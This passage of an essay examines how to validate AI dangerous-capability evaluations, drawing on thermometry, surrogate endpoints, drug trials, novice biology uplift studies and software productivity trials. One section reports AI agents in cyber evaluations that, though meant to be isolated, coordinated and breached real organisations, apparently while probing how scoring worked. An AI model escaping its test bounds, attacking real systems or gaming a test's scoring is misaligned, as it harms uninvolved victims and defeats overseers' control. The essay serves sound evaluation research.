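Franklin also describes checking for an error that is known to be present. When chemists had to dissolve a sample before measuring its spectrum, they expected to see the solvent's spectrum too, and finding it gave them confidence in the rest of the measurement. An evaluator could similarly leave a shortcut in one version of a cyber range on purpose and see whether her review of the logs catches the runs that use it.

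These checks show whether a test measures what is in the model. To calibrate a range as a predictor of attacks on companies, she would need models whose record of attacking companies she already knew.

### Improving a thermometer without a perfect one

The first thermometer makers had no trusted standard either. To read temperature from the expansion of a liquid, they had to know how the liquid's volume depends on temperature, and they could only find that out by measuring temperature. In his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists got out of this circle.

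The problem was a practical one, because different liquids gave different readings. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, reproduces these figures:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because their makers set them to agree there, but they can differ by more than 20 degrees in between. A capability evaluation could have the same defect. It might correctly clear very weak models and flag very strong ones, but be wrong about the models in between, where release decisions are hardest.

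Chang calls the way out "epistemic iteration". As The HPS Podcast explains it, people start from an imperfect position and use what they learn to correct it. Their sense of hot and cold was reliable enough to show that early thermometers roughly worked. They could then use thermometers to correct that sense, for instance when lukewarm water felt hot to a cold hand.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to reject some types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He compared thermometers of the same type. If two gave different readings in the same conditions, at least one had to be wrong, so the type was unreliable. Mercury thermometers did badly on this test because their readings depended on the kind of glass, while air thermometers did better.

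Evaluators could try this with cyber ranges that two teams build separately from the same specification, using the same model to attack both. If the model took over one network in 80% of attempts and the other in 20%, evaluators would know, without attacking a real company, that the specification had left out something important. Close agreement would prove less, because both teams might have left out the same thing, such as the staff. Evaluators can find such shared omissions only by comparing the test with something outside it.

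### Novices in a laboratory

One of the best comparisons so far comes from biology. In 2025, leading models were beating experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. On the Virology Capabilities Test, published that year by Götting and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. A reader might have expected from these scores that such models would greatly help a beginner.

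Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together represent making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Over eight weeks, 76 participants worked with the internet alone. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The assessors didn't know who had used a model.

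The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with models managed it and five without. The full results were as follows, where a ratio above 1 favours the models:

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
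| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Few people finished the core sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

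Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with language models also got further through the tasks. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

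The written tests therefore seem to have correctly shown that the models knew something useful, but they poorly predicted how much that knowledge would help a beginner. Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons. Experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. The participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% never uploaded an image for analysis. In molecular cloning, people with access to the models ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often gave wrong details. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

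In a companion study, subject experts and skilled forecasters also predicted the trial poorly. They expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core sequence, and the 27% was far too high. However, their forecast implied that the model group would succeed 2.25 times as often as the internet group, and the trial doesn't rule that out, because its wide interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

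Whether a ratio of 1.4 is reassuring depends on how large an effect would be dangerous. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define uplift as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, and give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that matters for safety. The pooled interval excludes a ratio that large for a typical task. They recommend planning studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting such an effect, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They also recommend that researchers who find no significant difference test directly whether the effect is small enough to ignore. But a ratio can mislead when success is rare, because a rise from one in a million to five in a million is also a ratio of 5.

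The trial is itself a test whose conditions differ from deployment. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials secretly, which made their work easier than a criminal's. But they couldn't ask another person for help or study the subject at home, and they had only eight weeks, which made it harder. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. The result also describes average novices, while a government may worry more about the most capable one in a hundred.

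### Programmers on their own projects

Researchers can observe software development much more directly, because the work is not dangerous. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed that it had saved 20%.

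Benchmarks from the same period gave a different impression. On METR's own test suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Those tasks are scored automatically and need little background, whereas the developers in the trial worked on code they already knew, in large projects with high and often unwritten standards. In a follow-up, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two such projects on its own. It passed the projects' automatic tests in 38% of attempts, but none of the passing solutions that METR reviewed was good enough to use without changes.

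METR later repeated the trial with newer tools and reported early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought this probably understated the benefit, because many developers didn't submit tasks they were unwilling to risk doing without AI. The data therefore left out the tasks where AI helped most.

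The second trial shows why an evaluator can't use the exaggeration found in the first to set a fixed discount for all later benchmark scores. Within about a year, the estimate for the same kind of work changed from a slowdown to a probable speed-up. The trial had also become harder to run because people had come to depend on the tools. Speed on single tasks is only one step towards useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that coding activity grew much faster than releases.

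### When a test reached real targets

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had meant them to attack it. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. Anthropic had disclosed later in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported.

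In these cases, the test came to include some of the real conditions it was meant to represent. When a model takes over a cyber range, it may have succeeded only because the range was artificial. That doubt largely disappears when the model breaches a real organisation's network, which nobody built for the test. The breaches show that these models can get into at least some real systems.

Incidents also provide some evidence about propensity, which AISI's ranges can't. OpenAI's agents went beyond the network they were supposed to attack. But they were in a cyber evaluation, so the breach doesn't show how often an agent doing ordinary office work would attack anyone.

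The breaches are much weaker evidence of what a criminal could do, because a criminal might not be able to afford hundreds of agents, and the released version of a model may have safeguards that the evaluated version lacks. The breaches also don't show how often such attacks would succeed, or against which defences. That would require knowing how many other organisations the agents tried and failed to enter, and what protection each of them had.

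A count of incidents has the same weakness. If $N$ is the number of attacks, $p$ the share that succeed and $d$ the share of successful attacks that become public, the expected number of known incidents is

$$k = N \times p \times d$$

Three known breaches could result from 10 attacks, if 60% succeeded and half of the successes became public. They could also result from 3,000 attacks, if 1% succeeded and a tenth of the successes became public. An evaluator who knows only $k$ can't tell these cases apart, although the first would suggest a very dangerous model and the second a rather ineffective one.

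Known incidents are also unlike the unknown ones. An AI company keeps detailed logs of its own agents, so it can discover afterwards that they attacked someone. Criminals don't publish their logs, and a victim may never learn that the intruder used AI. A careful attack is less likely to be discovered than a clumsy one, and a failed attack may leave nothing to report. Evaluators who relied only on public incidents would probably expect AI attacks to be easier to detect than they are.

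With two independent lists of incidents, researchers can estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose that victims report 20 incidents, AI companies find 10 in their own logs, and 5 appear on both lists. The companies found 5 of the victims' 20, or a quarter. If the 10 they found are also a quarter of all incidents, there were 40 in total. This estimate is too low if spectacular attacks are more likely to appear on both lists. It also leaves out attacks with stolen models, which no company could find in its logs.

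Even one incident can improve an evaluation by exposing something its designers left out. A range that runs one agent at a time would never have shown hundreds of agents sharing what they had learned. Evaluators can now add that to their tests. This is epistemic iteration, but the correction comes only after harm to a real victim has begun.

### Scores as surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have long used surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about. Showing that a drug prevents strokes may take years, so researchers often measure blood pressure instead. A benchmark score has a similar role when a developer uses it in place of a measure of the harm people could do with the model.

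It is not enough for a surrogate to be correlated with the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter requirement. If $Z$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome, then

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

For blood pressure to be a valid surrogate for stroke, the drug's whole effect on strokes has to show up in blood pressure. Once researchers know a patient's blood pressure, learning whether the patient took the drug should not change their estimate of the patient's risk of stroke. A single trial cannot establish this for other drugs, so researchers also compare many trials to see whether drugs with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome.

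The heart drugs that suppressed irregular beats but increased deaths show what can happen when doctors trust a surrogate too early. Torcetrapib, a drug meant to prevent heart disease, is another example. People with more HDL cholesterol tend to have fewer heart attacks, and torcetrapib raised HDL by 72% and lowered harmful LDL cholesterol by 25%. But in a trial of about 15,000 patients, which Barter and colleagues reported in 2007, 93 people taking it died, compared with 59 in the other group. The drug also raised blood pressure, which could not be detected by measuring cholesterol.

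A model's benchmark score can likewise rise for reasons that have little to do with the real task. For example, its developer might train it on similar questions, which raises the score without making the model more useful to a novice in a laboratory. A new model could also be more dangerous while the surrogate stayed the same, if it scored no better on written questions but was much better at noticing when a beginner has misunderstood.

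Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to validate proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. Researchers would describe tasks along several dimensions and calculate how similar any two are. They would extend findings from a proxy to the dangerous task only if the proxy first predicted performance on other safe tasks within a set distance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that prediction could count as strong if, for example, the proxy accounts for more than 25% of the variation in new data.

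That is a low standard for a release decision, because a proxy that accounts for 25% of the variation still leaves a typical error $\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 87%, as large as the error from guessing the average every time. The proposal also relies on a scale of similarity, and nobody can directly check that the scale still works for dangerous tasks. Its advantage over a general appeal to likeness is that other researchers could show that the scale predicts badly for safe tasks.

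### Whether AI can be tested like a drug

Doctors often prescribe drugs without knowing in detail how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. Some philosophers and medical researchers want to treat AI the same way. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski examine this comparison for machine learning in medicine. Drugs and machine learning systems both rest on statistical associations, owe little to theory and have workings that are hard to inspect. Ratti and Zuchowski argue that these similarities don't show that trials will work for AI. Long practice has shown that trials work for drugs despite these features, so the comparison can suggest a research strategy but can't guarantee its success.

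The strategy taken from medicine starts from the observation that a drug becomes a treatment only with the right dose, timing, patients and other conditions, which researchers discover gradually. A trial programme should therefore describe the conditions under which the drug works and where it stops working. For an AI system, the description would cover who uses it, on what equipment and with what data, what it is meant to be used for, and how well it performs and by what measure.

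Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish two kinds of reliability. A system has ensemble-reliability if it works under the conditions its developers have described. It has use-reliability if people can tell from that description whether it will work somewhere new. A doctor makes this kind of judgement when she decides whether a patient is enough like the people in a trial.

They don't discuss dangerous-capability evaluations, but the distinction applies to those evaluations too. Repeated runs of The Last Ones show how reliably a model can take over that network. A full description of the range's conditions also helps a reader judge what might happen at a company. The reader still has to compare the range with the company, so the description doesn't end the similarity regress, but it shows what to compare. The evaluation's purpose matters too. AISI's token cap, for example, is better suited to tracking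 progress than to deciding whether a model is safe to release.

One large difference between drugs and dangerous capabilities is that medical researchers can often run a trial on the people they want to learn about, whereas nobody could assign criminals at random to receive a new model and then count the victims. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a medical trial that assigned 80,033 women attending breast screening to have their scans read either by two people or by one person with AI. The two groups had similar rates of cancer detection, and the staff using AI had much less work.

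The other difference is that a criminal has no reason to use an AI model only under the conditions in which it was evaluated. A doctor does try to stay within the conditions under which a drug is known to work, because the drug tends to become less reliable outside them.

### From past models to the next one

A drug made next year will contain the same molecule as the one tested in the trial, but an AI developer keeps releasing new models and needs an answer about each one before trial results are in. Hong and colleagues finished their eight-week trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a new model before the trial ended, and participants were free to use them.

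*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping the model version fixed during a trial, so that researchers know what caused the result. It also advises treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of model, task, users and setting, rather than about AI in general. Both recommendations are sensible, but a developer who follows them gets clear results about a model that may already be out of date.

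Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest using older trials to forecast the uplift of newer models. Researchers would collect trials of several models and fit an equation that links each model's uplift, $U$, to its scores on public benchmarks, $BM_1$ to $BM_n$:

$$U \sim \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \dots + \beta_n BM_n$$

The coefficients $\beta$ give the effect of each score on the forecast. For a minor new version, a developer would then need only the benchmark scores, and could reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose forecast crosses a set limit.

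This treats benchmarks as surrogate endpoints, and it needs far more trials than exist. With five benchmarks, an equation of this form can usually fit the results of five trials perfectly even if the scores have nothing to do with uplift. The forecast is also least reliable for a model that scores much higher than any in the trials. Suppose three older models scored 30, 40 and 50 on a benchmark and gave uplifts of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. A straight line predicts an uplift of 2.2 for a new model that scores 90. A curve that rises by 20% for every ten points fits almost as well, giving 1.0, 1.2 and 1.44, but it predicts 3.0. A trial with an interval as wide as 0.74 to 2.62 could not show which forecast to use, because 1.4 and 1.44 are too close together.

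Evaluators can reduce the problem by running old and new models on the same tests and checking whether the new one succeeds and fails on the same tasks. If it mostly does the same things a little better, the old trials are more likely to apply. A developer can also give a new model to a limited group and run a quick trial with them before releasing it more widely. Evaluators can also publish a forecast for each model before its trial, to build up a record of their errors.

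Even a good record leaves a gap. Suppose that evaluators have checked their forecasts for $k$ generations of models, and that the error for the next generation is as likely to fall at any place in the ranking as any of the earlier errors. The chance that it will be the largest so far is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

After four generations, that is one in five. The calculation assumes another likeness, this time between the next model and the earlier ones. A developer has most reason to doubt this assumption when the new model can do something that no earlier model could.
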